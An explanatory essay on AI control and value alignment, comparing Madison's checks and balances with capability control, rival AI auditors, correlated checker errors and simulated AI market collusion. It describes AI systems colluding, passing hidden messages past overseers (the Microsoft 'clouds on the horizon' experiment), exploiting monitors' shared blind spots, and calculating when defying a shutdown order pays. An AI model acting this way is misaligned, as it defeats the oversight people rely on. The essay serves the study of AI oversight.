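In his 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky separated capability from motive to expose the common mistake of inferring what an AI will do from what it could do. For example, someone might argue that because a superintelligence could make cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. This argument leaves out whether the superintelligence would want to make them. Yudkowsky found the same gap in arguments that an AI able to wipe out humanity would do so, and that one able to save millions of lives would save them.

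He called the distinction "a useful slice but an anthropomorphic one", because it assumes that a mind's motives can be separated from the rest of it. He preferred to describe an AI as an optimisation process, meaning a system that steers the world towards particular outcomes. His example was a visitor whose friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can confidently predict that they will arrive at the airport, even though he cannot predict a single turn.

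Some recent work on training suggests that varied reinforcement learning makes a model both more capable and more inclined to seek reward. If so, developers cannot always adjust ability and motive independently. Limiting power and shaping values are categories for sorting what developers do, and a single training run can belong to both.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the division a more academic form in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He distinguished internal constraints, which concern how an AI is built, from external constraints, which concern its relations with people. Internal constraints included limits on ability, such as building an AI that answers questions but has no goals of its own. He expected that approach to be unstable in the long run because somebody would eventually build autonomous systems. He therefore spent most of his discussion of internal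 constraints on values, and referred readers to *Creating Friendly AI* for a much longer discussion. External constraints would let people verify that an AI was benign before giving it free access to the world, even if they had designed it to be benign.

Chalmers and Madison use "internal" differently. Madison's two controls, voters and rival branches of government, both act on an individual official from outside, so both would count as external constraints in Chalmers's scheme.

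Chalmers also drew the boundary slightly differently from later writers, who count a limit on an AI's abilities as capability control even if it is built into the AI's design. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom used the terms "capability control" and "motivational control" in a paper on AI systems that only answer questions. They set aside the idea of having AIs restrain one another.

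Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made the division widely known. *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's notes on the start of the book's ninth chapter, explains that he borrowed his framing from the economics of delegation. A principal relies on an agent to act on the principal's behalf, but the agent may have other plans. Bostrom described two such problems in building an AI. A project's sponsor needs the developers to do what the sponsor wants, and the developers need the AI to do what they want.

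Employers and governments have long experience with the sponsor's problem, which closely resembles Madison's because all the parties are human. The developers' problem is newer. Bostrom argued that they cannot solve it by watching how the AI behaves, since an AI like his pi calculator might behave well only while it was weak. That leaves capability control and motivation selection, his term for value alignment.

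In Bostrom's scheme, institutional restraint is one kind of capability control, called incentive methods. A developer using these methods arranges the AI's surroundings so that cooperating is in its interest, much as the prospect of punishment or a bad reputation deters many people from misbehaving. Madison's removal of officials by election works the same way. Bostrom's chapter groups incentive methods with technical measures unrelated to politics.

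Incentives don't fit comfortably among limits on power. A fine leaves every action possible but changes which one best serves the agent's goals, as a participant in the reading group's discussion noticed. An incentive therefore works only if the agent wants something that the designer can give or take away. A politician who wants to stay in office will respond to the threat of losing it, while an AI that doesn't care about its position may not. A presidential veto, by contrast, can stop a bill even if its sponsors don't care about their careers. Madison's scheme contains both kinds of restraint, and those that depend on ambition are harder to transfer to AI.

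The reading group's notes also contain a doubt about capability control as a whole. Several of its methods seem only to delay the problem, because someone less careful may build an unrestrained AI that overtakes the restrained one. Like slowing down research, these methods would then be useful mainly for giving people time to find something better. According to the same notes, this may be too pessimistic, because a restrained AI could be almost as useful as one that shared its developers' goals, or could help people reach a more stable situation.

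Later in the book, Bostrom called capability control temporary and auxiliary. Madison also called his rival offices auxiliary, but he intended them to last. Anyone who expects to solve value alignment can rely on capability control in the meantime.

### A textbook's "checks and balances"

The language of constitutional government did appear in one influential account of AI safety. *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI*, a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, reproduces a passage from the third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The post describes the textbook as the dominant one in its field, used at 1,200 universities.

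Russell and Norvig credited Yudkowsky's chapter, by then published, with the view that designers should build in friendliness from the beginning while recognising that their designs may be flawed and that the AI will change. They concluded that the challenge was a mechanism design problem of developing AI systems "under a system of checks and balances" and giving them utility functions that stay friendly as the systems change. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules so that participants pursuing their own goals produce a result the designer wants. A utility function scores outcomes by how well they satisfy an agent's goals. Their conclusion therefore combines limiting an AI's power with shaping its values.

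The two authors saw a danger in fixing an AI's values permanently, but they also had good reason to worry about those values changing. If engineers in 1800 had built a very powerful AI and permanently given it the morals of their day, they wrote, it would now be fighting to restore slavery. But an AI that can revise its values might notice that people kill annoying insects partly because insect brains are so primitive, and apply the same reasoning to people. Checks might catch an AI drifting towards that conclusion. The passage doesn't specify whether the checks would operate between AIs, between people and AIs, or between parts of one system.

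On an online forum popular with people interested in AI safety, one reader asked where Yudkowsky had written what the passage attributed to him. The reader argued that Yudkowsky did not think the challenge lay in "mechanism design" or "checks and balances", if those terms had their usual meanings. Someone else suggested that an introductory textbook need not be exact about every term. The first reader replied that the same book explains mechanism design over several pages and that American students learn about checks and balances in high school, so Russell and Norvig had either misunderstood Yudkowsky's chapter or disagreed with it without saying so. The reader preferred their version and thought Yudkowsky had been too quick to dismiss a solution involving many agents.

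The reader was right about the chapter, which advised programmers not to assume that they could monitor or rewrite an AI against its will. Russell and Norvig may have meant only that a changing AI needs safeguards, as the passage concludes, and used the political phrase for convenience. Either way, the sentence is poor evidence that Yudkowsky took anything from Madison, although it gave some readers the impression that he had. An archived version of Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* uses the sentence to explain what a friendly AI is.

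The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2020, gives more prominence to values. Russell and Norvig introduce the "value alignment problem" in the first chapter and in their own voice, while the earlier edition had mostly surveyed what others thought. They recommend a machine that tries to satisfy human objectives while knowing that it is uncertain what they are. Such a machine has reason to ask permission and to let people switch it off. It accepts outside control because of its own objective, whereas Madison's controls had to work on officials who would rather be without them.

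### Whether Madison shaped the division

If Federalist 51 had directly shaped the division between limiting power and shaping values, the works that established that division should contain some trace of Madison, such as a citation, a borrowed phrase or an argument that closely follows his.

Citations of Madison are missing where they would be most natural. Yudkowsky did not mention Madison when he attacked the adversarial attitude, and did not draw on him in his 2006 chapter. In discussing constraints on values, Chalmers cited Hume's view that reason does not determine what someone wants, but not Hume's advice to treat every politician as a knave, which is much closer to Madison. Bostrom's chapter took its framework from economics. Christine Peterson, Mark Miller and Allison Duettmann later quoted Madison in support of having AIs restrain one another, but the two families already had their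 names by then.

Yudkowsky's wording in his 2006 chapter resembles Madison's ranking of a primary control above "auxiliary precautions." He describes an AI that does not choose to hurt humanity as the "primary and indispensable precaution" and warns that without it "no auxiliary defense" is safe. He may have half remembered Federalist 51, but "auxiliary" is an ordinary word for a backup. He also puts the character of the AI itself first, where Madison put the voters' power over their rulers. If he had been deliberately adapting Madison, he would probably have remarked on such a large change.

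Yudkowsky did discuss politics in the chapter, but mainly to explain how to specify an AI's goals. The first communists, he wrote, were idealists who had no Soviet Union to warn them and sincerely expected their revolution to improve workers' lives. Madison would surely have taken this as a reason to restrain idealists once they had power. Yudkowsky mentioned that power corrupted the communists, but his main conclusion was that someone who builds a favourite political system into an AI gives it a means without the end it was meant to serve. If the system makes people miserable, the AI has no basis for abandoning it.

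People reading Bostrom in 2014 didn't seem to be thinking much like constitutional designers either. In the reading group's discussion of capability control, a political scientist complained that too many commenters wrote about what "we" should do with an AI, as though all its designers would be careful and on the same side. Politics always has a "them", the political scientist wrote, and even one country has several security agencies that compete for money and keep secrets from one another. Madison might have made the same objection, and the political scientist evidently thought the other readers needed to hear it.

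The division is easier to explain through other sources, such as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The laws, from a 1942 story, require a robot to avoid harming people, to obey them and to protect itself, in that order of priority. When Yudkowsky searched for earlier technical work in 2006, he found mainly short papers that did not cite one another and shared no major reference except these laws. Asimov's laws do not separate limiting power from shaping values. They are part of the robot's mind, as values are, but they are worded as prohibitions and commands, like limits on someone who might want to do otherwise. Later writers had to decide whether a safe robot would be unable to break the laws or would not want to.

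Early computer scientists had already seen how the two approaches were related. In a 1960 passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence*, Norbert Wiener, a founder of the study of control systems, warned that people who use a machine "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively" had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. The purpose matters more when people are less able to interfere, which is also the core of the argument Yudkowsky made four decades later.

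The mathematician I. J. Good raised the prospect of machines too clever for people to interfere with. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues credit him with the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines become smart enough to improve themselves and quickly surpass humans. Good wrote in 1965 that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". His condition makes human control of the machine depend on the machine's own disposition.

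The same distinction also came from computer science. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, a response to a draft of Yudkowsky's chapter, pointed out that reinforcement learning already separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. The reward defines success, and the system learns how to get it. An engineer used to this arrangement would naturally treat a system's goals and its abilities as separate questions, without drawing on political theory.

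The habit of expecting the worst came from computer security. According to Wikipedia, the researcher Luke Muehlhauser urged people working on machine ethics in 2013 to adopt what the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the "security mindset", which means imagining how a system could fail instead of how it will work. This is much like Hume's maxim about knaves. But people could use security reasoning to argue either for limiting an AI's power or for shaping its values. It supports strict limits on what an AI can reach, and Yudkowsky also used it to argue against relying on such limits: "No system is secure that searches for ways to defeat its own security."

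If Madison influenced AI safety indirectly, the most plausible route is through economics. Brennan and Buchanan, who defended pessimistic assumptions about officials much as Hume did, wrote about constitutions in terms of incentives. Bostrom's principals and agents come from a related area of economics. Some constitutional thinking could have reached AI safety this way without being credited to Madison. That would be hard to show, though, because people can recognise the principal-agent problem without any constitutional theory, for example by thinking about a shop owner who worries about a dishonest manager.

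Madison therefore seems to have had little direct influence, at least on the works that established the division. They share a pattern of reasoning with him that is clearest outside Federalist 51. In Federalist 10, he chose between removing the causes of faction and controlling its effects, which is almost the same division. His contempt for "parchment barriers" also closely resembles Yudkowsky's impatience with carefully worded wishes. Both thought that a written limit would not hold against an agent with a motive to get around it. Madison turned to rival offices because he could not remake human character, whereas Yudkowsky expected to be able to design an AI's character and did not expect any rival to be strong enough to check it.

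People can arrive at the distinction between limiting power and shaping values independently. Serious deliberate harm requires an agent with both the ability and a reason to do it, so anyone who has to trust a powerful agent will think of taking away one or the other. The resemblance is a good reason to compare AI developers' problem with Madison's, but not a reason to adopt his answer. Whether developers should rely more on checks or on values still depends on how well each works on AI.

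### Motivations and options

In essays from 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a version of this distinction between an AI's motivations and its options. *Giving AIs Safe Motivations* covers the first, and *Controlling the Options AIs Can Pursue* covers the second. An AI seizes power only if it has the option to try and prefers that to its other options. Developers can therefore change its preferences or its options.

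"Options" is a better word than "capability" for some of what developers do. An AI agent without access to the company's bank account may be capable of making a transfer but lack the opportunity. The word also covers incentives. If developers offer an AI something it wants in return for cooperating, they make one of its options more attractive without changing its abilities. Madison's legislators had a similar incentive, since respecting the limits of their office could help them win re-election. But whether an option is attractive depends on what the AI wants, so developers who use incentives still need some knowledge of its motives.

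AI laboratories now try both to shape their models' values and to limit their models' power. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two lines of defence against a misaligned AI. The company would first try to train an aligned model, using AI to help people judge its behaviour. It would also monitor the model and control its access, to limit the harm if the training failed. Anthropic and OpenAI likewise publish descriptions of the character and conduct they want from their models, train the models accordingly, and restrict and monitor them when they are in use.

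Yudkowsky set out a similar ordering in *Niceness is the first line of defense*, a short wiki entry from 2017. He wrote that designers of a sufficiently advanced AI should begin by building one that does not want to hurt anybody, and should treat all other measures as backstops. He even advised them to design at first as if the backstops did not exist, so that they would not be distracted from the AI's values. The laboratories don't go that far, and they put real effort into monitoring because they expect it to catch some bad behaviour by their current models. In the earlier formula's terms, they are treating e as well above zero, and they have reason to measure it again with each more capable model.

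## Whether rival AIs would restrain one another

AI companies already use AI models to monitor other models, because people cannot read everything that thousands of agents write. Some writers would go further and build a system of rival AIs on Madison's principle that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Nobody would then have to prove that any one AI is good, because other AIs with different aims would stop it from doing serious harm.

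Like Madison's offices, the AIs would have to be roughly equal in strength, able and willing to resist one another, and independent enough that they neither join forces nor all miss the same abuses. Developers could meet some of these conditions fairly easily, at least while no AI is far stronger than the others. Several companies sell models of similar ability, and a developer can let one model block another's actions. It is much harder to give an AI a reason to use that power, or to make its judgment independent of the system it watches.

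Even human officials often lack the motive Madison counted on. He expected members of Congress to defend Congress. "Separation of Parties, Not Powers", a 2006 *Harvard Law Review* article by the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, argues that American government mostly doesn't work that way. NYU Law's *A Theory of Government Reenvisioned*, a summary of a lecture Pildes gave on the subject, describes the central contest as one between parties rather than branches. The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) gives the example of Republicans in Congress who resist a Democratic president. They check the president for the sake of their party, and would have much less reason to resist a Republican.

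If Levinson and Pildes are right, the strength of a check depends on who holds the offices. A president whose party controls Congress faces less resistance than one whose opponents control it, although Congress has the same constitutional powers in both cases. AI systems could have their own equivalent of a party, a shared goal or loyalty that matters more to them than their assigned roles and that would not appear on a chart of which model monitors which.

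### Proposals for rival AIs

*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, 2017) makes the most openly Madisonian proposal, and opens with the angels passage. It treats large institutions as superintelligences, since a company or a state can solve problems that no single person could. On this view, people have lived with superintelligences for centuries, and the framers of the US Constitution had to design one that would not become a tyranny. The framers tried to avoid the worst outcomes, which the paper calls "depessimizing", rather than write down everything the public wanted and build a government to maximise it. The paper recommends the same aim for AI.

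Peterson and colleagues propose that many parties release advanced AI systems at the same time, to serve many different ends, with no system able to dominate. Designers would not have to settle what people ultimately want, a question philosophers have failed to answer in thousands of years. Peterson and colleagues compare the search for the right values to the old question of who should rule, and write that political thinkers made progress when they asked whether there had to be a single ruler. The researchers accept that checks and balances make a system slower and less efficient, but consider the tradeoff worthwhile.

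They are less convincing when they answer people who expect one AI to pull ahead suddenly. They argue that if developers can give that AI the right goal, they could use the same ability to set up a balanced population of AIs instead. But keeping a balance requires some control over what everyone else builds and how quickly. A company could succeed in training its own AI to care about people and still have no influence over its competitors.

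Rivals also can't check an AI that can break into their computers, so Peterson and colleagues put great weight on secure software. Researchers have proved mathematically that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its designers specified. Such a proof holds however clever the attacker is, provided its assumptions about the hardware are true, so it is one of the few structural constraints that a much more intelligent AI might not get around. But Peterson and colleagues say that a security mechanism that costs even 3% more than an insecure one is very unlikely to be widely used.

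Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the same three authors' later book *Gaming the Future*, suggests a motive that does not depend on attachment to an office. An AI that is a small player among many gains from rules that let it trade with the others, so it has an interest in defending those rules. The chapter concludes that people need not worry about the goals of AIs in such a world. That would be true only while each AI, and any group of AIs that might act together, gained more from obeying the rules than from breaking them.

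The book and the earlier paper both quote Sam Altman of OpenAI, who expected "many, many AIs" to stop the occasional bad one, much as a mostly good population restrains its criminals. According to Peterson and colleagues, Altman had looked to Madison's notes on the Constitutional Convention for guidance. But his argument is not very Madisonian, because it assumes that most AIs will be good, an assumption that Madison's rival offices were supposed to make unnecessary.

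The science fiction writer David Brin calls mutual restraint among AIs "reciprocal accountability". His *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?* argues for a diversity of artificial minds that compete under fair rules and expose one another's errors and abuses. *Can dumb apes plan for future AI* (Brin, 2023) names markets, democracy, science, courts and sports as arenas where people have made competition useful in this way, imperfectly but better than by any other method. All five have rules and referees. Brin's first condition for extending the method to AI is "individuation", which means that the most advanced AIs must be separate individuals with incentives to remain so, because he thinks they could not otherwise be rivals.

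Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, describes a more modest version that a single company could try. His Cold Takes blog post *High-level hopes for AI alignment* uses the phrase "AI checks and balances" for arrangements in which some AI systems supervise and criticise others. The auditors would be rewarded for different things than the systems they audit. For example, if a company worries that its agents will save security flaws they find for later use, it could train other models whose only reward comes from finding and patching such flaws. Revealing a flaw would then earn these models more reward than almost anything else they could do with it. If several of them compete, and each scores well only by finding something the others missed, none can rely on the others to conceal a flaw.

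This comes close to Madison's link between an official's interest and the office. It works best where results are easy to verify. A tester can confirm a security flaw by exploiting it, but nobody has such a simple test for whether a plausible business plan hides a trick. Karnofsky compares the human referee to an eight-year-old who hears one adult accuse another of deceiving the child, and who may be unable to tell which adult is right.

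### Collusion and copies

Karnofsky also worried that the AIs might coordinate against people. An AI auditor with unintended aims might serve them best by not reporting the worst problems it finds. Madison expected conspirators to distrust one another, but AIs might not. *Welcome New Players*, a chapter from Foresight Institute, notes that AI agents that could inspect each other's source code might be able to prove how the other will behave, and could then cooperate where people would not dare to. The chapter welcomes this as a way to make trustworthy deals, but warns that AIs might use it to cooperate better with one another than with humans. Today's language models can't offer such proofs, because nobody can yet work out everything a model will do from its weights.

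AIs can, however, pass each other messages that people miss. The chapter describes an experiment in which an AI had to give investment advice while holding bad inside news about Microsoft. It was not allowed to disclose the news, but it could discuss the weather. When asked about Microsoft, it wrote about clouds on the horizon, which a human would have seen only as an odd remark about the weather. A second AI worked out what the remark meant and adjusted its investment advice.

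AIs may be able to collude without exchanging messages or having bad intentions. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, argue that agents that behave well on their own can drift into collusion through repeated interaction. Two pricing agents in a market might each pursue profit as instructed, and learn from experience that cutting prices provokes the other to do the same. Prices would then stay high although nobody had proposed fixing them, and testing each agent alone would reveal nothing wrong.

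The problem is most acute when the AIs are copies of one model. A company might use the same model to write software and to check it for sabotage, changing only the instructions. A human inspector has a salary, a reputation and personal motives separate from those of the person being inspected, but it is not obvious that the copy checking the software has any interests separate from those of the copy that wrote it.

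Whether copies of an AI would restrain one another depends on what they want. If each wants a high score for its own work, their interests can conflict, and a reward for catching the other misbehaving may be enough to make them rivals. If they want the same outcome in the world, such as the release of a particular piece of software, neither needs to be the one that achieves it, so they have reason to cooperate. If AIs lack human selfishness, as Yudkowsky expected, rivalry between copies will be harder to arrange.

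Karnofsky recommends using different models, including weaker ones with different limitations, so that a deceptive AI would have to fool a varied group. But he also points out that an auditor much like the AI may be harder to fool than a person, because it has learned the same tricks. A developer therefore has to choose between an auditor that understands the system well and one that has less in common with it, or pay for both.

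### People outside the contest

Even if the AIs remain rivals, they will restrain one another only from doing things that at least one of them objects to. Two factories on the same river may compete fiercely for customers and report each other for stealing designs while both pour waste into the water. Their rivalry does not protect the people downstream unless one of the factories depends on those people or someone makes a rule on their behalf.

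Madison's rival officials also had to answer to voters. Competing AIs would have no such reason to consider people unless people could remove them or had something they needed, and it is uncertain how long either condition would last. Human treatment of animals is a discouraging comparison, since states have been rivals throughout history and their rivalry has done very little to improve the treatment of cattle. *Welcome New Players* attributes the treatment of animals to the lack of institutions for voluntary dealings between species. It expresses the hope that humans, unlike animals, can establish such institutions before they need them.

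Rivalry can also make things worse for bystanders. The same chapter warns that if one military power believes another will soon have an AI capable of taking over the world, it has a reason to attack first. This holds even if such an AI is impossible to build, as long as people believe in it. The chapter makes this a good argument against projects to build a single dominant AI, but a balance among many AIs would face the same danger whenever one of them seemed about to pull far ahead of the rest. Madison's branches could wait and see what the others did, because a president who lost one dispute with Congress would still be in office for the next.

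### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

Checks can fail together without any collusion. Correlated failure is the tendency of several checks to fail in the same cases because they share a cause. Suppose two AI checkers each miss a fraction p of violations. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same violation with probability p². If their mistakes have correlation r, the probability is

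p² + r × p(1 − p)

The second term is the covariance of the two checkers' misses, which is zero when they are independent. With p = 10%, two independent checkers would both miss 1% of violations, 90% fewer than one checker would miss alone. At r = 0.5, they would both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%, only 45% fewer. At r = 1, the second checker misses everything the first one misses, so adding it does not reduce the number of missed violations.

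Researchers have recently measured r for language models, mostly on tasks with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when different companies had built them on different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend among 130 models.

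Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models in a role closer to that of a checker, judging which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three competing companies, were right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Two of them made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Leading models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42 on average) as three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between leading models and small open models was much lower, at 0.07.

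If those correlations applied to two checkers that each missed 10% of violations, the results would be:

| Pair of checkers | Correlation | Violations both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 1.0% |
| A leading model and a small open one | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| Leading models from different companies | 0.42 | 4.8% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok (average pair) | 0.56 | 6.0% |
| Two identical checkers | 1 | 10.0% |

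The small model's row makes it look better than it is, because small models make more mistakes. In the study, they were right only about two-thirds of the time. When Hossain and colleagues took a majority vote of six leading models and five small ones, the result was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok achieved on their own. A weak but independent checker is more useful if its objection prompts a closer look than if it gets an equal vote.

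For larger groups, a common summary is the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as the group does. With n judges and an average correlation of r, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) takes its title from this formula. Its nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the test, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), seventeen models that interpret images were worth fewer than three independent voters.

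Even these figures can be too optimistic, because correlations between pairs do not determine how often a whole group fails together. For example, suppose three checkers each miss half of all violations. Two are independent, and the third misses a violation exactly when the other two both catch it or both miss it. Every pair is then uncorrelated, yet all three checkers together miss a quarter of violations, twice the one-eighth expected if they were fully independent. If the third instead misses a violation only when exactly one of the others does, the pairs are still uncorrelated, but the three never all miss the same violation.

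Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 got the same 17 problems wrong, or 5.2% of the total, compared with about 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs of models. Seventeen problems is a small sample, and errors in the answer key could also make every model appear to fail. But Chen found a similar excess in programming tasks, so adding more models to a group of AI checkers probably would not remove all its blind spots.

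Some of the measured correlations overstate how similar the models are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models from different companies, but part of that is an artifact of the calculation, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports an exception to the general pattern. The errors of Claude and Gemini, the two best performers on 62 tasks, had a correlation of only 0.12, while the other models' errors were almost identical. Developers who want independent checkers should therefore measure the correlation on the task they care about, since models from different companies may or may not err independently.

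All of these studies measured ordinary mistakes on questions that nobody had chosen to fool the models. An AI trying to get away with something would act when its checkers were likely to miss it. If two checkers share a blind spot that covers 5% of possible violations, and the AI can find it, they may miss nearly everything it does. The formula is a reasonable guide to accidents and careless misbehaviour, but for a capable opponent its estimate is closer to a best case. An independent check of another kind, such as a fixed limit on how much money an agent can spend, may then help more than adding another model.

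### Experiments with AI institutions

Researchers have also begun to build small institutions out of AI agents. In *Democracy-in-Silico*, Srinivasan and Patapati (2025) simulated societies of 17 agents: ten citizens, four legislators from different parties, a prime minister, a news outlet and a mediator. They gave the agents elaborate life stories, with traumas, fears and hidden agendas, and ran each society for ten legislative sessions, with a budget crisis in the fourth and a water shortage in the ninth. A program scanned the agents' statements and writing for signs that they were trying to entrench their own power, such as proposals to silence the opposition or bypass the legislature, and combined these signs into an index.

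With weak rules and unmoderated debate, the index averaged 1.85. It fell to 0.92 when the researchers added a charter, and to 0.45 when they also had the mediator steer debates towards compromise. Srinivasan and Patapati conclude that institutional design can align a society of AI agents. The drop is large, but the charter was a set of principles in the legislators' and prime minister's instructions, telling them to protect minority participation and put public welfare first. That is closer to telling officials to be good than to giving them rivals. The index mostly measured language, and agents with such instructions would probably talk less about crushing the opposition. The researchers also ran each version only a few times, and all three versions they reported used the same electoral system, so the results don't show whether a different one would have helped.

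Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) ran a tougher test in a companion paper to Pierucci's, also called *Institutional AI*. Two AI-run firms sold the same two products and decided each round how much of each to make. The price of a product fell as total output rose. The firms could not talk to each other, but they could keep notes and see past prices, quantities and profits. They could collude by dividing the market, with each firm concentrating on a different product. The researchers measured how far the firms specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, and compared the results with what competing firms would do in the same conditions. They then graded each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe).

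They ran the market 90 times under each of three regimes. With no rules against collusion, half of the runs reached the severe grade of collusion. In the second, the firms' instructions banned collusion, and 44.4% of runs still reached that grade. One model, GPT-5 Mini, colluded more on average with the ban than without it. In the third, a program monitored the market and punished suspicious patterns with warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profits, then suspension. Severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs.

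The reasoning behind the penalties is the same as for any fine. Collusion stops paying when

chance of punishment × size of penalty ≥ extra profit from colluding

If dividing the market earns a firm an extra 100 and the program punishes it one time in four, the penalty must be at least 400 to deter it. The penalty can work even if the firm doesn't care about consumers or understand why anyone objects to collusion.

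Madison had watched state legislatures ignore their constitutions, so the failure of the written ban would not have surprised him. The charter in *Democracy-in-Silico* was also only text, but it seemed to work much better, probably because the simulated politicians were judged largely on what they said. The firms could profit by ignoring their instructions, and the researchers measured what they did, so the market experiment is the better guide to how agents behave under pressure.

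It supports enforcement much more than it supports rivalry. The two firms competed directly, but without enforcement their competition did not protect consumers from either of them. Pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. The difference came from an outside authority, a referee in Brin's terms, that could take the firms' money and had no business of its own in the market.

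That referee's success also has limits. It fined firms partly for specialisation and market dominance, which the experiment also used to measure collusion, so the firms may have learned to avoid those patterns rather than to compete. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could learn to game the referee's fixed thresholds. The experiment also used fairly lightweight models in a market with only two firms, and gave the firms no way to tamper with the program that fined them.

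Simulations like these are more informative when an arrangement fails than when it succeeds. If modest AI models can divide a market without communicating, stronger ones probably can too. But a system of fines that restrains modest models might not restrain one that could study the detector for weeks or persuade the people who maintain it to change the settings. A simple program could serve as the detector only because every sale in the market was public and collusion left a pattern in the sales data. Judging whether a scientific result is honest or whether a piece of software contains a hidden weakness would probably require another capable AI, which would have its own blind spots and perhaps its own interests.

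## What hold weaker parties have over a stronger one

Madison considered the rulers' dependence on the people a more important control than rivalry between their offices. This dependence restrains rulers only if the people have something the rulers need or can do something the rulers fear. Hume had already considered what would happen to a group with neither advantage.

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined rational creatures living among people but too weak, in body and mind, ever to resist them or make them "feel the effects of their resentment". He thought that people would owe these creatures "gentle usage" out of humanity, but not justice. The creatures could own nothing, since they would have to give up whatever people wanted, and only human kindness would protect them.

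This follows from Hume's theory that justice, by which he mainly meant respect for property and promises, exists because it is useful. He tested the theory by imagining different circumstances. If nature supplied everything without limit, nobody would bother to divide it into property. If all people cared about others as much as themselves, nobody would need to hold a neighbour to a promise, which is close to Madison's case of government by angels. A great inequality of strength also makes justice useless, because the strong gain nothing by restraining themselves. The philosopher Annette Baier points out in *Hume on Resentment* that the imagined creatures can obey, give up possessions and resent their position, so only their weakness excludes them from justice.

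This is more plausible as a prediction of what the strong will do than as an account of what they owe the weak, which many readers will reject. Hume gave three real cases. Humans, he wrote, plainly stand in this relation to animals. Europeans imagined that they stood in it to the native peoples of America and abandoned both justice and humanity, so kindness failed when it was the only protection left. In many countries women could own no property, and men acting together were strong enough to keep it that way. Yet Hume thought women could usually "break the confederacy" through their influence on individual men, so they did not need to become stronger than men as a group.

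### When defiance pays

One inequality covers both Madison's dependence and Hume's resentment. Suppose a powerful agent is considering whether to defy the people who are supposed to control it, for example by ignoring an election result or an order to shut down. Let d be the chance that they stop it, G its gain if it succeeds, P the penalty if it fails, and V the value of the continued dealings with them that it gives up either way. Defiance pays when

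(1 − d) × G − d × P > V

The table compares a human ruler with a far stronger agent, using numbers invented for illustration.

| | Human ruler | Far stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that others stop it (d) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Gain from success (G) | 100 | 100 |
| Penalty for failure (P) | 200 | 50 |
| Value of continued dealings (V) | 20 | 1 |
| Expected result of defiance | 40 − 120 = −80 | 90 − 5 = 85 |
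| Does defiance pay? | No | Yes |

The chance of stopping the agent, d, has the largest effect. If d fell to 0.1 for the human ruler and nothing else changed, defiance would bring an expected 70, far more than the 20 the ruler would lose in dealings. Rearranging the inequality shows that defiance stops being worthwhile once d reaches (G − V) / (G + P), which is about 27% for the human ruler and 66% for the stronger agent. If people could not improve their odds against the stronger agent, they would have to raise the penalty from 50 to 890, or the value of continued dealings from 1 to 85, to deter it. Madison's primary control therefore depends on rough parity. Voters can remove a president because no president could easily defeat everyone who would enforce the result.

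The inequality describes an agent that cares only about its own goals. An agent that minded hurting people would subtract the harm from G, and might then have nothing to gain. A very rich AI might also consider human possessions too trivial to take, although if the other values in the inequality stayed the same, the stronger agent would benefit from defiance for any gain above about 7.

### Living under the same law

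The economist Robin Hanson thinks that people could be safe among far more capable AIs without matching their strength or sharing their values. In 2009 he compared people in that position to retirees choosing a foreign country to live in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they look for low prices and safety from theft and violence, and care much less about what the locals value. If the same laws that kept the peace among AIs also protected human property, people could live comfortably on their savings even though they no longer ran the world.

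Hanson gave his reasons in *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010), a reply to Chalmers's paper on the singularity. Early humans feared strangers because their ways of keeping the peace worked only among people they knew. Trade, contracts and treaties have since allowed people to live alongside foreigners with very different values. These arrangements depend much more on making commitments and monitoring important actions than on empathy. Hanson accepted that richer newcomers might outbid people for scarce things such as houses with sea views, and that horses fared far worse when cars arrived, because most could not earn enough to cover their upkeep. But people can save, and he thought that modest savings and secure property rights would be enough to support many descendants. His argument therefore depends heavily on property rights, since the horses had no property to support them.

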